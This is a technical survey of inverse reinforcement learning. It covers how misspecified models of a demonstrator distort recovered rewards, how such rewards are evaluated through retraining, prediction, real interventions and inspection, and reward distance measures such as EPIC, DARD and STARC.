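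Shah and colleagues replaced the planner with a neural network built to imitate planning calculations, which they trained in two ways. In the first, they used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to teach the network how the demonstrator plans, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks. In the second, they knew no rewards. They trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.

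For comparison, they also trained networks on a fixed assumption about the demonstrator and tried an exact planning calculation in place of the network. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an agent collects when it plans optimally for the inferred reward. The table shows the average score for each group of six demonstrators.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
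|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 75% | 85% |
| Network, planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, optimal at first and then adjusted | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation | 96% | 48% |

Across all twelve demonstrators, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the planner helped, because the exact calculation scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator and the learned planners scored about ten points less. The table supports this only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy ones, the exact calculation did about as badly as the network that assumed an optimal demonstrator. In these experiments, a wrong assumption about noise hurt performance far more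 than a wrong assumption about bias. But the scoring penalises bias only lightly, because an agent can do well by finding the best cell and staying there, and most of the biased demonstrators eventually reached that cell.

Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without starting from an optimal agent. The table below gives the results for the optimal demonstrator, and its last column shows the share of the demonstrator's actions that each method predicted in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

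| Method | True reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, optimal at first and then adjusted | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, trained from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without a normative assumption, the reward was worthless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead one to expect. Yet this method predicted behaviour best, so an observer who chose between methods by their predictions would have picked the worst reward. (Many cells have several equally good actions, which lowers every figure in the last column.)

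### How much error the standard models tolerate

Researchers can model the biases they know about, but some error will always remain. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. In their analysis, the demonstrator follows one behavioural model, while the observer assumes another and looks for a reward that would explain the behaviour if the assumed model were correct. The error is harmless if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

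| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking is undetermined even without error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| MCE | A wrong weight α and some others, which have no simple description | A wrong weight α |

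The optimal model is so fragile because it has to treat every mistake as indifference between actions.

The Boltzmann model does better, but only at identifying the best action. Suppose the demonstrator is more careful in B, choosing correctly 90% of the time there and 62% of the time in A. An observer who assumes equal care in both states infers that staying in A loses 0.5, which is right, and that leaving B loses 2.2, which is far too much. The observer still knows to go to B and stay there. But starting from A, switching at every step seems to lose 1.46 compared with the best policy, while never leaving A seems to lose only 1. The true losses are 0.33 and 1, so the observer ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

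Mistaking one noisy model for the other also causes errors. In the version of the world where "move" is unavailable in B, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator leaves A 62% of the time. Suppose the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state and is 0 in A, but assumes MCE behaviour. An MCE demonstrator values having a choice of actions, and B offers none, so the observer infers that B must be worth 1.47 a step to make up for it. The true value is 1. More data would not correct this error, and a machine using the inferred value would choose B over the third place, which is worth 1.3.

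The same paper proves that none of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition dynamics, even if the observer cares only about the optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that nearly correct parameters can still lead to a reward that is far from correct, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed a year earlier. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. Most unrelated pairs lie near 0.5. No standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

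An error in the assumed discount factor matters for the same reason that transfer fails: large potentials that cancel at one discount factor leave a residue at another. An error in the assumed dynamics matters because of successor redistribution, which Skalse and Abate illustrate with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves one cell right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so both make the demonstrator choose "right". An observer who believes the grid is not slippery thinks this action always leads straight to the right, and concludes that the demonstrator likes straight steps, even though the second reward function penalizes them.

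The 2024 paper also covers small errors in the observed policy, which may come from an unmodelled quirk or a limited sample. A behavioural model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. No continuous model can guarantee even a rough recovery of the reward when the observed policy is slightly off, and the Boltzmann and MCE models are both continuous. For example, an MCE demonstrator who values B at 0.01 a step heads there 50.1% of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 does so 49.9% of the time. The two have opposite preferences, but a tiny error in the policy is enough to mistake one for the other.

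### How far the worst cases reach

Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the overall size of the reward, which excludes rewards close to zero, does not help. A reward can reach the required size almost entirely through large shaping potentials, which have no effect on behaviour, while its preference for or against B is only 0.01.

A lower bound on the part of the reward that affects behaviour would help. Suppose the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, and the observer knows that the rewards of A and B differ by at least 1. An MCE demonstrator then heads for B at least 62% or at most 38% of the time, so an error of less than 12 percentage points in this frequency cannot reverse the observer's conclusion about which state has the higher reward.

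The error in the near-zero example is also less serious than its distance of 1 suggests. The measure ignores scale, so misjudging someone who barely cares about B counts as much as misjudging someone who cares deeply. That reassurance holds only if the observer knows the noise level, because behaviour does not otherwise reveal how much someone cares.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward can also make the results on the discount and the dynamics less severe. If the reward in the two-state world depends only on the state, an observer who assumes a discount of 0.5 for an MCE demonstrator whose discount is really 0.9 infers that B is worth 1.8 a step instead of 1, but still ranks policies correctly. Similarly, if a person with a discount of 0.9 passes up a prize now for another a step later, the later prize must be worth at least 1.11 times as much to them. An observer who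 assumes a discount of 0.89 puts the minimum at 1.12. Small errors do little harm here because the restriction rules out large potentials. However, the restriction has to be true of the demonstrator, and the observer usually cannot check that.

All these theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of rewards that the observer would confuse counts against a model, even if nobody has ever had such preferences. Skalse and Abate sketch a probabilistic version, which would require knowing what rewards people are likely to have.

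In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan analysed the same problem under stronger assumptions. According to Skalse and Abate, Hong and colleagues assumed that a single reward fits the data best, and many of their results also required strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit gets worse at some minimum rate in every direction away from the best reward. Shaping violates both assumptions because it changes the reward without changing the fit, so they can hold only if the analyst first restricts which rewards are allowed. Hong and colleagues left open whether strong log-concavity holds under typical circumstances. They also measured error by the Euclidean distance between rewards, which can be tiny for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders.

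### Evidence from biased and short-sighted demonstrators

Experiments with simulated biases are more encouraging than the theorems. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in *Human irrationality* (2021). According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

Biases can even be useful to an observer who knows about them. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person can approach one of two prizes at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the prizes are worth, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist goes for the larger prize despite the risk, which shows the observer which prize is larger.

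Recent work has begun to test better models of planning on real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method extends adversarial IRL by learning one reward together with several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything later. These planning horizons range from two to ten steps for crossing the road and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for overtaking on the highway. A separate network then estimates how far ahead people look in each situation. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in held-out episodes.

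| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, though behaviour cloning did better still without inferring any reward. The recovered reward changed much less. Its correlation with the reward from standard adversarial IRL was about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway, while rewards from repeated runs of the new method correlated at 0.80 and 0.87. Changing the planning assumption therefore altered the reward only slightly more than rerunning the training did. This is evidence against the reward being extremely sensitive to that assumption in these two tasks, but both methods could share the same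 error, and correlated rewards can still rank policies differently.

Kim and colleagues also looked for signs that the inferred depth measures something real. People whose depth varied less between situations reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30). Adjusting for task score weakened the correlation to −0.23, which cannot be distinguished from chance in a sample of 52. Stronger independent evidence of this kind could help separate goals from planning, which behaviour alone cannot do.

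Other researchers have modelled different limits. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Sounak Banerjee and colleagues that infers biases in what people pay attention to. They also cite the Google Maps work, where a model that planned ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with no planning limit.

The theorems show that small errors in the model can ruin the inference, but the experiments suggest that they often don't. Measurements on real people would show which is typical. The paid experiment that would test transfer could be adapted to make them. Experimenters would again pay people by a known rule, but would also induce measurable departures from the assumed model, for example by shortening planning with a time limit, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or by giving people false information about where an action leads. They would then compare the error in the recovered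 reward with the size of the departure for each behavioural model. Payment would not capture everything the participants want, since some will be bored or in a hurry, so the experimenters would also need a group with no induced departure to measure how much error remains anyway. A roughly accurate model of people would be good enough for many uses of IRL if the additional error grew in proportion to the departure, but not if small departures sometimes reversed the ranking of policies.

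## Judging a recovered reward by the behaviour it produces

Most papers measure the error in a recovered reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and adding up the true reward the policy collects. This method requires the true reward, so researchers mostly use it on simulated tasks whose rewards they wrote themselves. It dates back to the earliest work on IRL, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

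### What a score can hide

A high score shows that one learning algorithm, trained on the recovered reward, behaved well in one environment, but the reward can still be wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the method learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the wrong reward gets a perfect score, which is a false positive. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A test in a changed environment exposes the error only if the change makes it affect the agent's behaviour. If C had been closed off instead of A, the score would have stayed perfect.

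A low score can also mean two things: the reward is wrong, or it is right but training failed, which makes the score a false negative. Shaping can cause training to fail, as it might in the two-state world if the recovered reward is the true one shaped with a potential of 0 on A and −10 on B.

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q-value under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
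| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | move | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| B | stay | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| B | move | 1 | 11 | 11.5 |

The best plan is still to go to B and stay there. But at the start of training, the agent has not yet learned the value of being at B, and it receives a reward of −5 for going there and 11 for leaving. If training stops too early, the agent's low score makes a correct reward look worse than it is.

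Two checks help to tell the causes apart. The first is training the same algorithm on the true reward, as Fu and colleagues did with the damaged ant. This shows whether the algorithm can learn the task, although the recovered reward may still be harder to learn from. The second is comparing how much recovered reward the trained policy and the demonstrator collect. If the demonstrator collects more, a better policy existed and training failed to find it. If the trained policy collects more recovered reward but less true reward, the recovered reward is the cause.

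### Retraining from scratch

Adversarial methods produce a policy along with the reward. Scoring that policy saves a training run but is a weak test of the reward. These methods adjust the policy slightly after each change to the reward, so the policy has learned from a long sequence of rewards, of which the user receives only the last. GAIL is the extreme case. Its reward comes from the classifier and is constant once the policy matches the demonstrator, so a new policy trained on that final reward could do anything.

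In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested how serious this is in simulated walking tasks. They ran a GAIL-based method on 100 demonstrations from a trained program, discarded the resulting policy, and trained a new one on the final reward in the same environment. On the four-legged Ant, the new policy's true score was negative. On the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the Humanoid, its score levelled off at a mediocre value. Older methods such as maximum entropy IRL are less prone to this failure because they complete the inner loop every time.

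Sapora and colleagues then made three main changes to the method:

- The classifier learns from the steps of all past policies, so it does not forget what was wrong with the early ones.
- Five classifiers, each trained against its own policy, are averaged to give the reward, which makes it more reliable in states that any single policy rarely visits.
- The policy occasionally restarts from scratch, so the reward has to guide beginners as well as near-experts.

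New policies trained on these rewards did much better, though they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. To speed up learning, Sapora and colleagues added a potential found by an evolutionary search. The search ran for 300 generations of 64 candidates and favoured the potentials that helped a new policy learn fastest. With the evolved potential, new policies matched or exceeded the demonstrator on Hopper and Humanoid, and improved clearly on Walker and Ant.

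The evolved potential only shapes the reward, so the lower scores without it were at least partly false negatives. Finding the potential took 19,200 shortened training runs per task, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

The rewards also transferred to changed environments. Sapora and colleagues retrained policies in environments where 5% of actions were random, and on bodies with altered limb lengths and joint ranges. Policies trained on the shaped rewards did best in both tests, followed by those trained on the unshaped rewards and then those from behaviour cloning.

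### Three protocols in one paper

Some newer methods have no policy to score. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one, LFIRL, and evaluates it in three ways. LFIRL estimates the reward in separate stages without training a policy against it.

| Protocol | Tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Train a policy on the recovered reward and run it in the original environment | Three mazes and a robot kitchen | Success rate, or number of subtasks completed |
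| Use the recovered reward to tell good recordings from bad ones | Pushing a T-shaped block, and handling a pen with a robot hand | Share of recordings classified correctly |
| Compare the recovered and true rewards on the same steps | All six | Correlation of the values (Pearson) and of their ranks (Spearman) |

The second protocol needs no training, but it is a weaker test. A reward can separate good recordings from bad ones and still fail as a training target, because an agent that maximises it may find behaviour unlike any in the recordings.

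The protocols can give conflicting results. On the block-pushing task, rewards from Offline ML-IRL had a correlation of 0.45 with the true reward, yet they classified only 43% of recordings correctly, worse than guessing. On the same task, LFIRL had the highest rank correlation, but DIFO had the highest ordinary correlation. Averaged over all six tasks, LFIRL was highest on both measures, at 0.77 and 0.85, while no other method exceeded 0.69 and 0.76.

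### Small errors on the data, large losses after training

Even a very high correlation guarantees little about how an agent that maximises the recovered reward will behave. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 steps from the two-state world. The agent stays in B in 900 of them, moves from A to B in 99, and stays in A in one. One recovered reward is correct except that it gives 2 instead of 0 for staying in A. Another is the true reward shaped with a potential of 2 on B.

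| Recovered reward | Correlation with the true reward on the 1,000 steps | True return from A after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only about staying in A | 0.98 | 0 |
| Shaped | −0.99 | 1 |

The first reward is off by only 0.002 per recorded step on average. But an agent that maximises it never leaves A, because staying there forever is worth 4 and going to B to stay is worth 1. The agent therefore gets the lowest possible true return. The second reward looks almost like the opposite of the true one, but an agent that maximises it behaves perfectly.

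The error about staying in A barely affects the average because the recordings contain only one such step. Training, however, maximises the recovered reward, so it favours steps whose reward is too high, however rare they are in the data. If a step becomes half as common in the data, its error can double without changing the average, and collecting more data from the same source does not help.

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret that depends on the data in the same way. The bound includes a factor K, which must be large enough that no step is more than K times as common under an optimal policy for either reward as in the data. An agent that always stays in A repeats a step that makes up a thousandth of the data, so K is at least 1,000 and the bound is too loose to rule out any loss.

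One remedy is to check the reward on steps taken by the policy trained on it. In this example, that policy always stays in A, so the error would be obvious. But someone has to supply the true reward for the new steps, and retraining on the corrected reward may expose another error.

The shaped reward fails the comparison for a different reason. Correlation counts harmless shaping as an error, whereas reward distances remove shaping before comparing rewards. Without that step, a correlation partly measures how a method chooses among equivalent rewards. Chen and colleagues note that their first stage leaves an offset in every state undetermined, and they choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small. Some of LFIRL's success may come only from this rule suiting the six tasks.

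### Predicting held-out choices

Nobody can supply a human demonstrator's true reward, so researchers usually test a recovered reward by how well it predicts held-out data. For example, Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out paths.

This test is good at exposing errors caused by a small sample, such as the weight of 1.69 inferred from forty steps in the two-state world.

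Within a single environment, however, the log-policy reward predicts held-out behaviour as well as the true reward does. A poor prediction is therefore evidence against a reward or its behavioural model, but a good prediction may reflect only the demonstrator's habits. Testing the reward in an environment left out of the training data is more informative, provided the demonstrator has had time to adapt to that environment.

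Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, observe that economists commonly revise a model until it fits certain statistics of their sample, which makes the final fit less convincing. Held-out data also become a weaker test once researchers have used them to choose between versions of a model.

### Predicting the effect of a real intervention

Todd and Wolpin tested their model against experimental data that they had not used to fit it. From 1998, Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to receive none. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of how parents decide about births, schooling and child labour, using only data from the villages without payments and from the other villages before payments began, so no family in the data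 had received a subsidy. They estimated how parents weigh money against schooling from differences in what children could earn by working.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted attendance of 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys, compared with observed rates of 74.4% and 76.3%. This close match is only limited evidence that the model is accurate, because most of these children would have attended without the subsidy.

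Predicting the effect of the subsidy is a harder test, and the results were mixed. For girls in the subsidised villages, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 percentage points, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar effect for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model also overestimated attendance among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though measurements for that group were imprecise. The study later appeared in the *American Economic Review* as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

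A good prediction of this kind supports the model's account of how parents trade money against schooling, and the assumption that a peso of subsidy counts as much as a peso of wages. It is weaker evidence that the model found the true reward. The parents in the model value extra consumption almost linearly, so the subsidy adds a nearly fixed amount to the reward for attending school. All the shaped versions of a reward predict the same response to such a change, as with the subsidy in the two-state world. An intervention that altered the dynamics, such as tutoring that made pupils less likely to fail a grade, could distinguish between them.

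Few researchers can arrange an experiment on this scale, but an abrupt change in policy can take its place. Todd and Wolpin describe a 1992 study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise of a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A model of workers' preferences, fitted to data from before the offer, predicted the departures better than a purely statistical model did. Companies can also run experiments on their own customers. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues fitted their model of fiction readers to a control group, and that it accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed.

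### Reading the reward itself

A researcher can also check whether the recovered reward itself makes sense, though it can be hard to read because it may contain arbitrary shaping. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Erik Jenner and Adam Gleave to reshape the reward with a potential before plotting it. This reshaping doesn't change the optimal policy, so what the researcher learns from the plot may also apply to the original reward.

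The hard part is choosing the potential. A natural rule is to pick the version with the most zeros, because it has the fewest numbers to explain. In the two-state world, however, six shaped versions of the true reward tie for the most, with two zeros each.

| Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Likes being in B |
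| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Dislikes being in A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Likes arriving in B and dislikes leaving |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Likes two of the four actions |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Dislikes the other two |
| −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | Likes staying put in B and dislikes it in A |

All six are equally simple and fit the behaviour equally well. A researcher who sees only the first may wrongly conclude that the method has discovered a preference for B, when the apparent preference comes from the choice of potential. Inspection is more useful for finding faults. For example, a driving reward is faulty if it depends on the date stamp in the corner of the video and no potential removes that dependence.

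### What papers would have to report

Yu and colleagues conclude that no single way of evaluating a reward is enough. A reporting standard would have to make the different tests comparable between papers, and would need at least the following:

1. The origin of the policy behind each score. If the method trained it alongside the reward, the paper should also score several policies trained from scratch, and state the algorithm, the training budget and the spread between runs.
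2. The score of the same algorithm trained on the true reward, where there is one, and the amount of recovered reward that the trained policy and the demonstrator each collect.
3. A test under changed transition dynamics, and not just with an action removed or a known amount added to the reward. The researchers should choose the change before anyone sees the results.
4. The source of the steps on which the paper compares the recovered reward with the true one. These should include steps from a policy trained on the recovered reward.
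5. The rule that selected this reward from all those that fit the behaviour equally well, such as a reference action or a limit on size.
6. For human demonstrators, a prediction of how behaviour will respond to an intervention, published in advance, alongside the prediction of a model that infers no reward. The paper should report the predicted change as well as the predicted level.

Most of these items require little beyond the space to print them, but retraining requires a lot of computation. A comparison of nine methods on six tasks, the size of Chen and colleagues' study, would take 270 training runs with five fresh policies for each method and task, and another 270 for each changed version of the environments.

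## Measuring the distance between a recovered reward and the true one

A reward distance measures how differently the recovered and true reward functions rank policies. It compares the two functions directly, without retraining a policy.

### Why subtracting two rewards misleads

The obvious measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rewards at each step. In the two-state world, it gives the following results.

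| Pair of rewards | Euclidean distance | How they rank policies |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, and the same reward times 100 | 140 | Identically |
| True reward, and its shaped version | 2.4 | Identically |
| 0.01 for each step in B, and 0.01 for each step in A | 0.02 | In opposite orders |

Euclidean distance doesn't reliably show whether two rewards lead to the same behavior. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it far from the original without changing which actions are optimal, so a researcher relying on this distance would reject a recovered reward that is equivalent to the true one. The researcher could also accept a wrong reward, because two rewards close to zero can be almost equal and still send an agent to opposite states.

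### Canonicalise, normalise, compare

The remedy is to remove the harmless differences first, in three steps.

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or successor redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that is zero everywhere after the first step stays at zero.
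3. Compare: measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of distances this way (the name stands for standardised reward comparison). One of their canonical forms starts from any fixed policy π:

c(R)(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′) ] − Vπ(s)

Vπ(s) is the total discounted reward an agent collects if it starts in s and follows π. The formula therefore gives the advantage of taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so it cancels, and averaging over next states removes successor redistribution.

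Suppose the policy π chooses "stay" and "move" with equal probability in the two-state world. Under the true reward, its value is 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B. The canonical value of staying in A is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25, and that of moving to B is 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25. The four canonical values form a vector of Euclidean length 0.5, and dividing by that length gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so halving the distance between them gives a scale from 0 to 1.

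| Recovered reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Distance to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Shaped version | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Penalties of 1 and 10 for wrong actions | 0.625 | −0.625 | 3.875 | −3.875 | 0.46 |
| 1 for pressing "stay" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Wrong only about staying in A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
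| 1 for being in A | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

(The middle columns show the canonical values before normalisation.)

The reward for pressing "stay" is right in B and wrong in A. Its canonical form is at a right angle to that of the true reward, so the distance between them is √2/2, or about 0.71. Unrelated rewards lie near this distance rather than at the midpoint of the scale. The distance of 0.5 in the misspecification theorems corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a reward that far from the true one still partly agrees with it.

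The reward that is wrong only about staying in A had a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward on the 1,000 recorded steps. But its distance from the true reward is 0.92, close to the worst possible value, because the distance gives every action in every state the same weight, no matter how rarely it appears in the data.

Other choices of canonical form give similar numbers in this example. Skalse and Abate use the representative with the smallest Euclidean length, which changes the 0.46 to 0.48 and the 0.92 to 0.91.

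### EPIC: comparing rewards without knowing the dynamics

The first distance of this kind came from Gleave and colleagues, who called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It makes no use of the transition dynamics. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [ γR(s′, U, X′) − R(s, U, X′) − γR(X, U, X′) ]

where X and X′ are states and U is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for any step out of s falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, also falls by 1, so the change cancels. The other two terms do the same for s′ and for constants.

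The remaining steps use the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps, which ignores scale:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The user chooses where this sample comes from, and its source is called the coverage distribution. It also determines the factor K in the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues. In full, the bound says that an agent that follows the optimal policy for one reward loses, under the other, at most

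16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance

‖R‖ is the size of the reward used to measure the loss. K is the factor from the example with 1,000 recorded steps, the largest ratio of a step's frequency under an optimal policy to its frequency in the sample. If the coverage distribution in the two-state world gives equal weight to all eight combinations of state, action and next state, then K is 8 and the root-mean-square size of the true reward is 0.71, so the bound is 181 times the distance. No policy in this world can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.006.

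The bound is useful because it holds for any dynamics that meet the coverage condition. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of the rewards makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but training and scoring an agent in a grid where it cannot slip would have shown no difference.

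Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways and added a fifth reward, "mirage", designed to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They then trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

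| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
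| Adversarial IRL, with actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates good rewards from bad ones in both mazes. Adversarial IRL's rewards were bad, but the policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, so those scores did not reveal the problem. This is an easy test for the distance, though, because the four learned rewards fall into two widely separated groups. Within the better group, the reward with the larger distance did better after the wall moved.

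The mirage shows that the measured distance depends heavily on which steps are covered. The reward looks almost perfect under either random exploration, which rarely reaches the misleading spot, or the expert's behavior, which never goes near it. A mixture of the two reveals the error, because the expert's steps lead around the wall and random steps from there can reach the spot. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible steps broadly and leaving out impossible ones.

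### DARD: leaving out steps that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs every state with every other, so impossible steps are hard to exclude. In the two-state world, the observer could write the shaped reward as a function of state and action alone, with 1 for pressing "move" in A wherever that leads. Its EPIC distance to the true reward is then 0 if the sample contains only the four possible steps, and 0.85 if it contains all eight combinations of state, action and next state.

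The larger figure is a justified warning, since an agent with this reward never leaves A once the buttons in A are swapped. But it is justified only because someone defined the reward for all eight combinations. A neural network trained on real steps gives arbitrary values for steps missing from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

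Their dynamics-aware reward distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to draw more realistic steps. It replaces EPIC's random states with Y, a state that a random action leads to from s, and Z, a state that a random action leads to from s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [ γR(s′, U, Z) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(Y, U, Z) ]

Shaping still cancels. The last term can still include impossible steps, because Z may not be reachable from Y, but both states are close to s.

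Wulfe and colleagues tested the distance on a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls on its way to a goal, and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The distances below are calculated from steps taken by a policy that acts at random.

| Task and reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Balls: shaped on possible steps, noise elsewhere | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 |
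| Balls: fitted to reward labels | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Balls: fitted to comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: shaped on possible steps, noise elsewhere | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: fitted to reward labels | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: fitted to comparisons | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In the bouncing balls environment, the EPIC distance from the true reward is about as large for rewards that train excellent policies as for unrelated rewards. On Reacher, EPIC places the reward that trains a poor policy slightly closer to the true reward than the one that trains a good policy. DARD ranks these two rewards correctly, but only narrowly. The reward that leads to a return of 82 has a distance of 0.05, and the one that leads to a return of 33 has a distance of 0.06. The ranking stayed the same when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the exact model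 of the environment with a learned one.

DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as happens when a robot acts many times a second and its reward is the distance to a target. The noise in the learned reward is then larger than the differences between neighbouring steps. Wulfe and colleagues also give no bound on regret.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

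Skalse and colleagues set out to find a distance that is small exactly when one reward can safely replace the other. Their definition of safety covers every change of policy an agent might make, and not only the move to an optimal one. Suppose the recovered reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, so an agent might switch from π₁ to π₂. They prove two things about the true reward lost in the switch:

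- Every such switch loses at most U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance.
- Some such switch loses at least L × (best true return − worst true return) × distance.

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The upper bound rules out false positives, where the distance is small but the loss is large, and the lower bound rules out false negatives. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

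Both bounds have a geometric explanation. A policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each step, with later steps discounted. Its return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that step. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these lists, and a policy's return is higher the further it lies in that direction. If the angle between two rewards' directions is small, a change in policy that increases return under one cannot reduce it much under the other. STARC distances measure this angle, up to constant factors.

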